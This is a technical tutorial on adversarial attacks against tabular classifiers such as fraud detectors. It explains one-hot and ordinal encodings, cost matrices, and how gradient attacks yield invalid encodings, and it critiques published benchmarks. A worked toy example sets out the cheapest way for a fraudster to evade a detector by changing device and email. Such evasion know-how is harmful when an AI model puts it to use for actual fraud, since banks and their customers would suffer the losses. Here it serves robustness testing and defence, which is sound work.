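# Attacking categorical, one-hot and integer features in tabular classifiers

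## Discrete features, their encodings and the attacker's problem

A tabular classifier is a machine learning model that assigns a label to a record, such as one row in a bank's table of transactions. Every record has the same fields, called features, such as the amount, device type, email domain and number of past purchases. Banks use these models to detect fraud and score credit, and hospitals use them to support diagnoses. An adversarial example is a record that someone has deliberately changed to make the classifier give the wrong answer, and an adversarial attack is a procedure for finding one.

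Most research on these attacks began with images, where each pixel holds the same kind of number and an attacker can change thousands of them by amounts too small to notice. Many tabular features don't allow such small changes. A categorical feature takes one of a finite set of unordered values, with nothing between an Android phone and a desktop computer, and a count of purchases changes only in whole steps. Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed 53 studies of attacks on tabular models and warned that unrestricted methods from computer vision often produce unrealistic tabular records. The difficulties start with how to turn a record into numbers and how to measure a change, two choices that need little thought in image attacks.

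### A small fraud detector

An invented detector with three features will supply the arithmetic from here on. It computes a score,

score = 0.2 + device + email − 0.15 × (past purchases),

and flags the transaction as fraud when the score is zero or more. The attacker starts from a fraudulent transaction sent from an Android phone, with a free email address and two past purchases. Its score is 0.2 + 1.0 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 1.7, well inside the flagged range.

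| Feature | Value | Contribution to the score | Price of changing to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Device | android | 1.0 | (original value) |
| | iphone | −0.4 | $3 |
| | desktop | −0.5 | $2 |
| | other | 0.3 | $1 |
| Email | free | 0.8 | (original value) |
| | paid | −0.3 | $5 |
| | work | −0.6 | $8 |
| Past purchases | each one | −0.15 | $3 per extra purchase |

Each price is for changing a feature from its original value to its final one, so an attacker who considers "other" and then settles on "desktop" pays only $2 for the device. No single change of device or email gets the transaction through. The most effective one, changing the device to "desktop", still leaves a score of 0.2.

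### How categories and counts become model inputs

Linear models and neural networks do arithmetic, so they need a category such as "android" converted to numbers first. The usual method is one-hot encoding. According to the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python machine learning library, this encoding creates one binary column per category, and linear models and standard support vector machines need it. The column for the category present holds a 1 and the others hold 0. With the devices in the order of the table, android becomes (1, 0, 0, 0) and desktop becomes (0, 0, 1, 0). The attacker's whole record becomes eight numbers: (1, 0, 0, 0) for the device, (1, 0, 0) for the email and 2 for the purchases. Most vectors of eight numbers, such as any with two device columns set to 1, correspond to no record.

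One-hot encoding makes tables wide. In *Investigating Imperceptibility of Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, He, Ouyang and colleagues (2024) encoded the eight categorical features of the Adult income dataset into 98 columns, alongside only four numeric ones. A feature with thousands of values, such as a merchant's name, would add thousands more. For that reason, scikit-learn recommends one-hot encoding for features with few or moderately many categories. For features with very many categories, it suggests a different encoder that uses the training labels.

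Ordinal encoding is more compact because it gives each category a single whole number. These numbers have an order even when the categories don't. *Encoding of categorical variables*, a teaching page from the French computer science institute Inria, uses clothing sizes as an example. An encoder that numbers categories alphabetically by default maps S, M, L and XL to 2, 1, 0 and 3, which scrambles their natural order. For devices, the same default gives android 0, desktop 1, iphone 2 and other 3. A linear model fitted to these codes would have to give the iPhone twice the effect of the desktop, relative to Android, because of the alphabetical numbering.

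Numeric features can also be turned into categories by binning, which divides a feature's range into intervals and keeps only the interval each value falls in. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2023), in *Transferable Adversarial Robustness for Categorical Data via Universal Robust Embeddings*, split every numeric feature into ten bins, which let them treat all features as categorical, and found that more bins brought no improvement. Binning changes what an attacker can gain from a small step. If one bin holds zero to four purchases and the next holds five to nine, an attacker who starts with two purchases gains nothing by adding two more. Adding a third moves the value into the next bin, where the classifier treats five purchases the same as nine.

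Neural networks often replace the long one-hot vector with a short learned vector called an embedding. The network stores a table with one vector per category and looks up the one it needs. If the table is a matrix Q with one column per category, and x̄ is the one-hot vector, the embedding is the product Qx̄, which is the column for that category. Training adjusts the entries of Q along with the rest of the network. The fraud detector's list of device contributions is the simplest such table, with one number per device.

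Decision trees need none of this. A tree sorts records by a series of yes-or-no questions, and a gradient-boosted model adds up the outputs of many small trees. *FraudBench* (2026), a robustness benchmark for financial risk models, notes that these models remain strong baselines in fraud detection, so they matter to anyone testing a fraud detector. A single split can test whether the device belongs to some set of categories. LightGBM's *Features*, an overview of a widely used boosting library, explains how the library chooses that set. There are 2^(k−1) − 1 ways to split k categories into two groups, or seven for the four devices. Instead of trying them all, the library sorts the categories by a statistic of the training objective and looks for the best cut along the sorted list, which takes roughly k log k steps. One-hot columns work poorly for trees when there are many categories, because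 each split can separate only one category from the rest and the tree has to grow very deep.

Such a library treats the integer code for a category only as a label. LightGBM's *Advanced Topics* recommends integer codes for categorical features, but the splits ignore their order. Attacks that produce fractional values may therefore fail to run. *A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) applied eight perturbations to mixed-type datasets, but could report results for CatBoost, another boosting library, on only three of the eight perturbations. The other five produced floating-point arrays, which CatBoost's interface for categorical columns rejected. A neural network with one-hot inputs would have accepted the same kind of array and returned a score.

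### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let x be the original record, y its correct label and f the classifier's score. Write F(x) for the set of valid records that the attacker could actually reach from x, c(x, x′) for the cost of turning x into x′, and ε for the budget, the limit on the attacker's changes. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso (2023), in *Adversarial Robustness for Tabular Data through Cost and Utility Awareness*, state the attack as:

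maximise ℓ(f(x′), y) over x′ in F(x), subject to c(x, x′) ≤ ε.

Here ℓ is the loss, a number that grows as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker wants a wrong decision, which either happens or doesn't, and uses the loss as a substitute because it changes gradually and can guide a search. For the fraud detector, a standard choice is the logistic loss log(1 + e^(−score)), which equals 0.17 for the original record and 0.69 at a score of zero. This loss rises whenever the score falls, so maximising it is the same as minimising the score.

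With a budget of $10, the solution is a desktop with a work address, which costs $2 + $8 and scores 0.2 − 0.5 − 0.6 − 0.3 = −1.2. An attacker who only wants the transaction to go through doesn't need so wide a margin. A desktop with a paid address would do just as well, at a cost of $7 and a score of −0.9. The second form of the problem is therefore to find the smallest change that produces a wrong answer. *TabAttackBench* (He, Ouyang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks on tabular models, calls attacks of the first form bounded and those of the second unbounded. The names are slightly misleading, because an unbounded attack also keeps its changes small but has no fixed limit on them.

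The set F(x) matters more for tables than for images, where clipping each pixel to its permitted range is enough. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) describes the objective of CaFA, an attack designed for tables, as a search for a change that causes a misclassification, stays within a set limit and leaves a record that satisfies a set of constraints T. Some of these constraints are structural, such as requiring an age to be a whole number in a certain range or a device to be one of four. Others relate features to each other, usually by ruling out certain combinations of values. Dyrmishi and colleagues add a further group, features that an attacker cannot change, such as a date of birth. In their example of a relation between features, total debt must equal mortgage debt plus credit card debt. If an attack raises only one of these three values, any simple audit would reject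 the record.

Researchers disagree about whether the changed record must also keep its true label. Those who work on images usually assume it must, since a picture of a cat with altered pixels should still show a cat. Kireev and colleagues drop the requirement for tables, arguing that an attack is a valid threat if the attacker can produce the changed record and afford it. Dyrmishi and colleagues give an example that supports keeping the requirement. Changing an applicant's employment status from "employed" to "unemployed" alters a single field, but a lender that then refuses the loan has made no mistake. The two positions fit different features. A payment with a stolen card is fraud whichever device the thief uses, so changing the device doesn't change the true label. Employment affects how risky a loan is, so a tester has to distinguish a false entry on the form, which is an attack, from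 a real change of job, which is not.

### Why the usual norms fit badly

Attacks on images measure a change δ by a norm, a formula for the length of a vector. The common ones are L1, the sum of the absolute changes; L2, the ordinary straight-line length; and L-infinity, the largest single change. Applied to one-hot columns, each gives a constant. Replacing one category with another turns a single 1 into a 0 and a single 0 into a 1, so δ contains one −1, one +1 and otherwise zeros. Therefore

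- L1 length = 1 + 1 = 2,
- L2 length = √(1² + 1²) = √2 ≈ 1.41,
- L-infinity length = 1.

The L1, L2 and L-infinity lengths of a one-hot change don't depend on which categories are involved. Changing Android to "other" costs the attacker $1 and changing a free email address to a work address costs $8, but both changes have L2 length √2. Changing k categorical features at once gives an L1 length of 2k, an L2 length of √(2k) and an L-infinity length of 1, so the L-infinity length is the same for one changed feature as for twenty.

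An L-infinity budget below 1 therefore permits no change of category, while a budget of 1 permits every change to every categorical feature. In 2024, He and colleagues attacked models for three datasets of mixed type under an L-infinity budget of 0.3. They used two standard gradient attacks, the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly steps along the gradient of the loss and projects back into the allowed set. They then checked features such as sex and race, which an attack ought to leave alone, and found that neither method had changed them in any example. This follows from the budget, because an attack that can change each column by at most 0.3 can move (1, 0, 0, 0) no further than (0.7, 0.3, 0.3, 0.3), where the largest entry still marks the original category. DeepFool, an attack with no such limit, changed the recorded race in 648 of 6,513 examples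 when they ran it against a neural network on the Adult data.

Records that mix numeric and categorical features bring a second difficulty. He, Stevens and colleagues (2025), in *Crafting Imperceptible On-Manifold Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Data*, point out that changing a category takes a large, fixed L2 distance, while changing a numeric feature may fool the classifier just as well with far less. If numeric features run from 0 to 1, an L2 budget of 0.5 lets the attacker move one of them across half its range but forbids any change of device. Raising the budget to √2 allows one change of device, but it also lets the attacker move two numeric features from their minimum to their maximum. No single budget suits both kinds of feature. The 2024 experiments support this, since all four attacks tested on the mixed datasets changed mainly the numeric columns. On Adult, which has four numeric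 features and eight categorical ones, the fast gradient sign method changed an average of 3.68 features per record when attacking logistic regression.

Switching to another encoding creates a similar problem elsewhere. Under the alphabetical codes, Android is at distance 1 from desktop and distance 3 from "other", although "other" is the cheaper change. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso object to the idea behind these distances, which is that a norm is supposed to keep the change imperceptible. They ask whether switching from Android to iPhone, or changing the amount from $200 to $201, is imperceptible. That question has no good answer, and a fraudster has little reason to care about it.

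### Counting changes, Gower distance and cost matrices

The simplest replacement counts the features that differ. It works for any type of feature and suits an attacker for whom each extra change is a nuisance or a risk. The count has to run over the original fields, not the encoded columns. In *Realistic Robustness Evaluation of Tabular Data Driven Models*, Silva, Maia and colleagues (2026) apply the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two vectors differ, to one-hot columns, so a valid change of category always counts as 2. Their tool, AURORA, combines this with a Euclidean distance for the numeric features and discounts attacks whose distance exceeds a threshold equal to twice the number of categorical features plus the sum of the absolute medians of the numeric ones. Replacing every category in a record uses up only the categorical part of that threshold, so valid category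 changes alone can never exceed it.

Gower distance puts numeric and categorical changes on one scale. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* (2022), which uses changed records to explain a model's decisions, defines it as an average over all d features. A numeric feature contributes |z − x| / (max − min), its change as a share of its range, and a categorical feature contributes 1 if it differs and 0 if it doesn't. The result lies between 0 and 1. If past purchases ranged from 0 to 20, a change to a desktop plus two extra purchases, with the third feature unchanged, would have a Gower distance of (1 + 0 + 2/20) / 3 ≈ 0.37.

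Gower distance partly corrects the imbalance of the L2 norm, because changing a numeric feature across its full range now counts the same as one change of category. But it still doesn't reflect the attacker's effort. Twelve extra purchases would be enough to bring the score to −0.1. They would cost $36 and have a Gower distance of (12/20) / 3 = 0.2. Claiming to use an "other" device costs $1 and has a distance of 0.33. A test with a Gower budget of 0.25 would therefore allow the $36 attack and exclude the $1 one.

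A cost matrix avoids this by assigning a separate cost to each change. For a feature with t values, the matrix is t × t, and the entry in row j and column k is the cost of changing the feature from value j to value k. The total cost of an attack is the sum of these costs over all features. In their work on robust embeddings, Kireev and colleagues require only that keeping a value has zero cost. The cost of changing j to k may differ from the cost of changing k to j, and an entry may be infinite when the change is impossible.

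Their cost estimates for real fraud datasets depend on the feature's value and the direction of the change, and some are infinite. An email address at one common domain costs $0.12. Another domain is available only with a subscription to an internet provider, which they assume costs $50. Some domains no longer accept new users, so the cost of an address there is infinite. Changing the reported device type costs $0.10, the minimum they allow. In a dataset of bank account applications, switching from a free to a paid email address costs $10, and switching back costs $0.10. Another feature in that dataset counts the distinct email addresses seen on a device. The attacker can raise this count for $0.10 but can't lower it, because they can't alter the records. For numerical reasons, the computations replace infinite costs with $10,000, a hundred times the largest budget tested.

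The costs in such a matrix affect how accuracy changes with the attacker's budget. Kireev and colleagues used a dataset of about 600,000 card transactions to train neural networks to resist attackers with various budgets, then attacked each network with the budget it was trained to resist. Accuracy fell steeply for budgets below $1, which cover the cheap changes. It then levelled off, because a few more dollars allowed no new changes, and dropped again once the attacker could afford the expensive email domains. A norm that treats all domains as equally distant could not produce that plateau.

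Additive costs can also be written as a weighted L1 length on one-hot vectors. The weights w are the row of the cost matrix for the original value, and the cost of a change is the sum of w times the absolute change in each column. For the attacker's device, the weights are 0 for android, 3 for iphone, 2 for desktop and 1 for other. A switch to desktop changes two columns by 1 each, so it costs 0 × 1 + 2 × 1 = $2. Kireev, Kulynych and Troncoso had used a cruder version for training models, which multiplies half the unweighted L1 length by the cost of the cheapest change available for that feature. Under that version, a switch to any of the three other devices would cost $1. It never overstates a cost, so it includes every attack the attacker can afford, but it also includes some that the attacker can't afford.

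The robustness estimate then depends on the prices, which a defender has to guess. In their paper on cost and utility, Kireev and colleagues argue that a lower bound is enough, because a model that withstands attackers with low costs also withstands those with higher ones. This is right, but only if the guesses really are lower bounds. If a domain priced at $50 turns out to be available for $1, a robustness figure for a $10 budget is worth very little. Adding up the prices of separate features is another simplification. An attacker who buys access to an established account may get a new email address and a purchase history in one payment, in which case the sum would overstate the cost.

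The same paper also lets the budget vary from record to record, since an attacker who stands to gain $2,000 will spend more than one who stands to gain $200. If g is the gain and τ is the smallest profit the attacker will accept, the attacker proceeds when g − c(x, x′) ≥ τ. This is the original problem with ε = g − τ.

### How many records there are to try

With discrete features one could, in principle, just try everything. If a record has n features with d possible values each, there are d^n records. The number that differ from the original in exactly k features is

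C(n, k) × (d − 1)^k,

where C(n, k) counts the ways of choosing which k features to change, and each of them can take any of d − 1 new values. For 20 features with ten values each, three changes give 1,140 × 729 = 831,060 records, which a computer can score without difficulty. Five changes give about 915 million, and the complete space holds 10^20.

A budget greatly shrinks the set of records an attacker can reach. In the fraud detector, an attacker with $10 can reach 24 records, counting the original, and eight of them score below zero. All 24 can be listed by hand in a minute. Real models have more features and cheaper changes, and even algorithms that search only part of the space are slow by machine learning standards. Kireev, Andriushchenko and colleagues report that a graph search takes between 1 and 10 seconds per example. At that rate, one pass over a training set of 100,000 records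 would take between about 28 hours and 12 days, and training against attacks needs many passes. This is the practical reason for relaxation, which replaces the discrete choices with a continuous set that contains them so that an attack can use gradients.

### What the attacker can observe

A white-box attacker has access to the model's parameters and gradients, while a black-box attacker has access only to its outputs. Dyrmishi and colleagues divide black-box attacks into score-based attacks, which use the fine-grained number the model computes, and decision-based attacks, which use only the label. Some attackers fall between white-box and black-box because they know, for example, the type of model or the training data. An attacker without direct access can also build a substitute model, attack it, and hope that the same attack works on the original.

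The fraud detector shows how much these distinctions matter with discrete features. A white-box attacker reads the contributions from the table. A black-box attacker who receives scores can reconstruct them with seven queries: the original record, the three other devices, the two other kinds of email and one extra purchase. Each difference from 1.7 reveals one contribution because the model adds them up. An attacker who learns only whether the detector flagged the transaction gets the same answer from all seven queries. No small step shows which direction is better, and the attacker has to make two changes at once or add many purchases to make progress.

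White-box access is normally the worst case for the defender. He and colleagues give this as a reason for restricting their 2025 benchmark to white-box attacks, which they treat as an upper bound on a model's vulnerability. With categorical features, the bound holds only if the attack can use the extra information. A gradient attack that never changes a category explores a small part of what the attacker could do, and a black-box search over actual records may well do better with less information. Gradient attacks are even less suited to tree models, whose score stays constant until a record crosses a split. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, even when the attacker knows every split. The 2024 study by He and colleagues left out tree models for this reason, although these models perform strongly on tabular data.

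## Invalid encodings: how standard attacks produce them and how to detect them

Standard gradient attacks treat every column of an encoded record as a separate number, as they do each pixel in an image. They don't require exactly one device column to be 1 or the purchase count to be a whole number.

### One gradient step, then ten

The fast gradient sign method makes a single move. It computes the gradient of the loss for each column, keeps only the sign, and moves every column by the same amount ε in the direction that raises the loss:

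x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ℓ).

The fraud detector's loss rises when its score falls, so each column moves against its own contribution. The android, other and free columns go down, while iphone, desktop, paid, work and the purchase count go up. With ε = 0.48, the attacker's transaction becomes

- device: (0.52, 0.48, 0.48, −0.48),
- email: (0.52, 0.48, 0.48),
- purchases: 2.48.

Implementations usually clip the encoded columns to the range 0 to 1, which turns the −0.48 into 0. The clipped vector scores 0.2 + 0.088 − 0.016 − 0.372 = −0.1, so the attack appears to have worked, but the vector decodes to the original transaction, which scores 1.7. The largest device entry is still android, the largest email entry is still free, and 2.48 purchases round to 2. No L-infinity budget below 0.5 can change which entry is the largest, as with the budget of 0.3 in the previous section.

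PGD repeats the step. The run in the table has a budget of 1 and takes ten steps of 0.1, clipping after each one. It starts from the original record, although PGD normally starts from a random point nearby.

| Step | Device columns | Email columns | Purchases | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0) | 2.0 | 1.70 |
| 4 | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4, 0) | (0.6, 0.4, 0.4) | 2.4 | 0.20 |
| 5 | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | −0.18 |
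| 10 | (0, 1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 1) | 3.0 | −2.05 |

The score drops below zero at step 5, when three devices are tied at one half. By step 10 the transaction comes from both an iPhone and a desktop, and its email address is both paid and work. No real transaction with three purchases can score as low as −2.05, since the lowest possible score is −1.35, for a desktop with a work address. Clipping can't prevent this because it is applied to one column at a time. Projecting the device columns together onto the simplex would prevent two devices from both being set to 1, but it would still allow fractions.

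### Two devices at once

A double 1 can reverse the result of a test. Against an attacker who can change only the device, the detector is robust, because even the best choice, desktop, leaves the score at 0.2. Now set the iphone and desktop columns both to 1:

0.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = −0.2.

The vector appears to evade detection. A budget doesn't catch the mistake either, since the weighted L1 length from the previous section gives the change a cost of $3 + $2 = $5. A test that accepted this vector would count an attack as successful even though the attacker could not carry it out.

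### Why the model still returns a confident score

Linear models, neural networks and trees do not check that their input is a valid encoding. A linear model multiplies columns by weights and adds the results, which works for any eight numbers. A neural network with an embedding table Q computes Qx̄ in the same way. If x̄ has two 1s, the product is the sum of two embeddings, and if it has fractional entries, the product is a blend of several, so the later layers receive a point that no training record produced. A tree that splits on one-hot columns sends the two-device vector down the iphone branch at one split and the desktop branch at another.

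The fraud detector's prediction is also more confident for the impossible transaction than for any real one with the same number of purchases. If the detector converts its score to a probability with the logistic function, the PGD vector, which scores −2.05, has an 11% probability of fraud, while the desktop transaction with a work address and three purchases has 21%.

The training data don't settle what these scores should be. The device columns of every real record add up to 1. One can therefore add 1 to each of the four device contributions, subtract 1 from the constant, and leave the score of every real transaction unchanged. The constant becomes −0.8 and the contributions become 2.0, 0.6, 0.5 and 1.3. A desktop with the original email and purchases still scores −0.8 + 0.5 + 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.2. The scores of invalid vectors do change:

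| Device columns | Original detector | Rewritten detector |
|---|---|---|
| Desktop only | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| iPhone and desktop | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| All zeros | 0.7 | −0.3 |

The two-device vector no longer evades detection, but a vector with no device now does. A gradient attack would find it because every device contribution in the rewritten detector is positive, so each step lowers all four columns and clipping leaves (0, 0, 0, 0). The two detectors make the same decision about every transaction that can exist, but an attack that ignores validity exposes a different weakness in each. Training could produce either detector, depending on things like regularisation and the starting weights.

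An all-zero encoding can be valid. Some encoders drop one category's column and represent that category with zeros in the remaining columns, and others use all zeros for a category that was absent from the training data. A tester has to know which convention the pipeline follows.

### Negative entries, in-between codes and mismatched columns

DeepFool has no fixed budget and often produces values outside the range 0 to 1. On a linear model, it moves each column in proportion to its weight, just far enough to reach the decision boundary, and then overshoots slightly. Restricted to the device columns, with an overshoot of 2% and no clipping, it turns android into (−0.16, 0.46, 0.58, −0.35), which scores −0.03. The largest entry has changed, so the vector decodes to desktop, but the attack fails after decoding because a desktop scores 0.2, which is still on the original side of the boundary.

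Alphabetical ordinal codes produce different faults. Android has code 0, so a step of 0.48 upwards gives a device value of 0.48, between Android and desktop, and the same step downwards gives −0.48, below the lowest code. Rounding always gives some category, but which one depends on alphabetical order. An attack that moves gradually from Android towards iPhone has to pass through desktop.

Counts and other whole numbers become fractions in the same way. In a diabetes dataset used by He and colleagues (2024), DeepFool changes one patient's age from 24 to 32.69, and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which searches for a small change that fools the model, changes it to 24.32. Rounding makes the age a whole number again, but it also changes the record, which may then no longer fool the model.

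Errors in derived columns are harder to spot because each value can be valid on its own. The COMPAS dataset on reoffending risk contains both a person's age and an age category. In one of the study's examples, DeepFool changed the age from 80 to 18 but left the category at "Greater than 45". In another, it changed the age from 83 to 18 and the category to "Less than 25", a match that He and colleagues call most likely coincidental. DeepFool does not account for the relationship between the two columns.

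### Decode, re-encode and score again

The same procedure exposes most of these faults. It compares the attack's output with what the pipeline would have produced from an actual record.

1. Undo any scaling, so that a category is again either 0 or 1.
2. Decode the vector to a raw record. For each categorical feature take the category with the largest entry, noting ties and all-zero blocks, and round the counts. Leave out every field that can be computed from others.
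3. Run the raw record through the full preprocessing pipeline, using the same code as in production, including derived columns, binning and scaling.
4. Compare the result with the attack's vector, allowing a small tolerance for floating-point error. A larger difference in any column means that the encoding was invalid.
5. Score the re-encoded record and work out its cost from the original. Count a success only if the record evades the classifier and the attacker can afford it.

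Applied to the vectors above, with a budget of $10, this gives:

| Attack's output | Score of the vector | Decoded record | Score of the record | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single gradient step, ε = 0.48 | −0.10 | android, free, 2 purchases | 1.70 | $0 |
| iPhone and desktop both 1 | −0.20 | iphone, free, 2 purchases | 0.30 | $3 |
| | | or desktop, free, 2 purchases | 0.20 | $2 |
| DeepFool on the device | −0.03 | desktop, free, 2 purchases | 0.20 | $2 |
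| PGD, ε = 1 | −2.05 | iphone, paid, 3 purchases | −0.95 | $11 |
| | | or desktop, paid, 3 purchases | −1.05 | $10 |

All four vectors appeared to evade detection, but they all fail the comparison in step 4. Only the PGD vector decodes to a record that actually evades detection, and whether the attacker can afford that record depends on how the decoder breaks the tie. A decoder that takes the first of several equal entries picks the iPhone, which is a dollar over budget, so it is worth scoring every tied candidate.

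An invalid vector can therefore still point to a real attack, so step 5 matters as well as step 4. A tester should report both the success rate, calculated from re-encoded records only, and the share of outputs that fail the comparison. However, a low success rate after decoding is weak evidence of robustness. The single gradient step decodes to an unchanged transaction, but an attacker could have evaded the detector for $7 by using a desktop and a paid address.

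Testers can easily overlook the instruction to leave out computed fields. If a tester treats the age category in COMPAS as an ordinary input, the 18-year-old in the over-45 group decodes and re-encodes without any change. Only a pipeline that recalculates the category from the age will show the mismatch. Detecting other impossible combinations, such as a total that doesn't equal the sum of its parts, requires explicit rules.

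### How scaling hides the fault

An entry of 0.48 in a column that should hold 0 or 1 is easy to notice, but much less so if the pipeline standardises all its columns, including the one-hot ones. Standardising subtracts the column's mean and divides by its standard deviation, so for a category with frequency p, each entry x becomes (x − p) / √(p(1 − p)).

Suppose half of the training transactions came from Android phones, 30% from iPhones, 15% from desktops and 5% from other devices. After standardisation, the valid encoding of a desktop becomes (−1.00, −0.65, 2.38, −0.23), and the two-device vector becomes (−1.00, 1.53, 2.38, −0.23). Every number in the second vector also occurs in real records, because a 1 in the iphone column is scaled to 1.53. The vector therefore passes a check that each column stays within its observed range. Checking that the columns add up to 1 no longer works, because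 valid encodings don't add up to 1 after scaling either.

Decoding without undoing the scaling can also pick the wrong category. If an attack produces a vector that is (0.6, 0, 0, 0.4) in unscaled units, the largest entry belongs to android. In the scaled version, (0.20, −0.65, −0.42, 1.61), the largest belongs to "other", because scaling stretches rare categories the most. Going from 0 to 1 takes 2 scaled units for android and about 4.6 for "other", so the same L-infinity budget gets an attacker less than half as far towards "other" as towards android.

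### What the published numbers reveal

Papers seldom print the vectors their attacks produce, but the average number of changed columns can reveal invalid encodings. If a dataset has n numeric and c categorical features, two valid records can differ in at most n + 2c encoded columns, since changing a category alters two columns. If the average exceeds that limit, some of the encodings must be invalid.

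*TabAttackBench* allows this check. He et al. ran five attacks and a random-noise baseline against logistic regression and three neural networks on eleven datasets, three of which contain categorical features. They one-hot encoded the categorical features and scaled the numeric ones to between 0 and 1. After trying budgets from 0.01 to 1, they used 0.3 to compare the three L-infinity attacks: the fast gradient sign method, PGD and the basic iterative method, which is PGD without the random start. They measured sparsity as the share of encoded columns that an attack changes.

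| Dataset | Encoded columns | Most that a valid change can alter | Fast gradient sign, logistic regression | PGD, multilayer perceptron |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 105 | 21% | 43% | 52% |
| COMPAS | 58 | 41% | 56% | 55% |
| Electricity | 14 | 64% | 72% | 75% |

Every average in the last two columns is above the limit. On Adult, 43% is about 45 columns, but a valid change can alter at most 22. Moving 45 columns by 0.3 each gives an L2 distance of 0.3 × √45 ≈ 2.01, close to the reported average of 1.96. So the benchmark measured these vectors as the attack left them, with fractional entries in their one-hot columns.

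The attack's success rate on Adult was 99.97%. If that rate was also measured on the undecoded vectors, it overstates, by an unknown amount, what an attacker could do. With a budget of 0.3, decoding returns every category to its original value, leaving only the changes to the six numeric features. Those changes may still fool the model in many cases, since 0.3 of a feature's range is large, but only scoring the decoded records would show how many.

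The benchmark's most surprising result about categories has a similar explanation. Against the neural networks, the fast gradient sign method and the basic iterative method left the categorical columns almost untouched, while PGD changed about half of them. Noise left over from PGD's random start is a more likely cause than the one He and colleagues suggest, which is that PGD's projection makes it well suited to the discrete one-hot space. The random start adds noise to every column, and half the time clipping removes it from a one-hot column because it would push a 0 below 0 or a 1 above 1. The Electricity dataset has seven numeric columns and seven one-hot columns, so noise alone would change 7 + 3.5 = 10.5 of the 14, or 75%. Against the multilayer perceptron, PGD changed 74.9% of the columns, the random-noise baseline changed 74.7%, and the basic iterative method, which has no random start,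 changed 49.7%.

He and colleagues say the other attacks avoid categories because flipping at least two columns at once takes too large a perturbation. An earlier version of the paper adds that the many columns may dilute the perturbation. The first explanation fits DeepFool and the Carlini and Wagner attack, which minimise L2 length. It doesn't fit the fast gradient sign method, which gives every column its own allowance of 0.3. That method should change any column with a non-zero gradient, unless clipping intervenes. When it changes none of the categorical columns in a neural network, the most likely reason is that no gradient reaches them, perhaps because the network converts them to category numbers before looking up their embeddings. Anyone who sees no categorical changes should check the gradients before drawing conclusions about the attack or the model.

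Some of the benchmark's figures need care for other reasons. The text gives an L2 distance of 4.42 for PGD against logistic regression on Adult, but a budget of 0.3 per column over 105 columns limits the distance to 0.3 × √105 ≈ 3.07. The full results list 1.95, which is within that limit. They also show the Carlini and Wagner attack changing 99.8% of the columns in that setting, by a total distance of only 0.05, whereas the text gives its sparsity on the mixed datasets as 0 to 2%. The two sparsity figures could be compatible if only one includes tiny changes.

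Outlier detection cannot replace re-encoding because it misses many invalid vectors. The benchmark flags a vector as an outlier when it lies too far from the centre of the data, after accounting for correlations between columns. This test flagged 39% of the vectors that PGD produced against the multilayer perceptron on Adult. But PGD changed more than half of the columns on average, over twice as many as can change between valid records, so nearly all of the vectors must have been invalid.

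The 2024 study by He and colleagues tested five attacks, taken from an existing software library, on three models and five datasets. Its distances appear to describe records with decoded categories, while those in the benchmark describe raw vectors. For the fast gradient sign method against logistic regression on Adult, again with a budget of 0.3, the study reports an L2 distance of 0.56. That is close to 0.3 × √4 = 0.6, the distance produced by changing only the four numeric features, each by the full budget. The study's printed examples also show categories by name. Most of the difference between 0.56 and the benchmark's 1.96 comes from fractional entries that decoding removes, so the larger figure does not mean that the attack was three times as disruptive.

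The two studies' success rates aren't comparable either. In the 2024 study, this attack's success rate was 84.95%, almost the same as the model's accuracy of 85.26%, and the two figures are similarly close on the other datasets. This would happen if the attack reversed nearly every prediction, including the wrong ones, which then became right. In that case, 85% would be close to the maximum success rate.

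The 2024 study also shows how decoding can make an attack appear to respect features that should not change. Against the multilayer perceptron, DeepFool changed marital status in 1,096 Adult records, in addition to the changes of race mentioned earlier. The fast gradient sign method, PGD and the Carlini and Wagner attack changed no such feature in any record. He and colleagues warn against crediting these three attacks for this, because they have no rule protecting such features and were unable to change one-hot columns. A robustness test built on those attacks would therefore also fail to test the one-hot features that an attacker can change.

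### Freezing or dropping the categories

A tester can avoid producing invalid categories by freezing the categorical columns, which means setting their part of every attack step to zero, or by dropping those columns and training a model on the numeric features only. LowProFool, a 2019 attack designed for tabular data, handles only numeric features, and He and colleagues ran it only on their two purely numeric datasets. Of the six earlier works whose encodings He and colleagues list in the benchmark, one dropped all categorical features, one gave categories integer labels, two used one-hot columns with an L2 distance, and two binned the numeric features instead.

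Freezing is correct for a feature that the attacker can't change, such as a date of birth. Freezing any other feature leaves out part of the attack. With device and email frozen, the fraud detector's attacker can only make more purchases. A $10 budget pays for three, which lowers the score to 1.25. A tester would conclude that the detector is secure against anyone with less than $36, the price of twelve purchases, when evasion actually costs $7.

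Dropping the features also changes the model under test. A detector trained without device and email has to rely more on the purchase history, so it may be easier or harder to evade than the one the bank uses. Testing it therefore can't establish how robust the bank's detector is, even against an attacker who changes only numeric features.

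## Relaxing one-hot vectors and rounding back to a category

A gradient attack avoids most invalid encodings if it treats the columns of a feature as a group. It keeps the four device entries non-negative and their sum equal to 1. The attack can then pass through (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0), half Android and half desktop, but it can't reach (0, 1, 1, 0). It must still turn the fractions into a category at the end, and this step causes most of the problems when the attacker has a budget.

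### The simplex

The simplex is the set of non-negative vectors whose entries sum to 1. With three categories it is a triangle, and with four it is a tetrahedron. Its corners are the one-hot vectors, and every other point is a weighted average of the corners.

A set is convex if it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Any convex set that contains the one-hot vectors must therefore also contain all their weighted averages, which make up the simplex. This makes the simplex the smallest possible convex relaxation, which is why Kireev and colleagues call it the tightest one in their paper on robust embeddings, where they use it. A record with several categorical features has one simplex per feature.

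Projected gradient descent is workable on the simplex because the simplex is convex, so small steps can add up. If an attack instead projected to the nearest one-hot vector after every step, a small step away from (1, 0, 0, 0) would always return to (1, 0, 0, 0) and the attack would never move.

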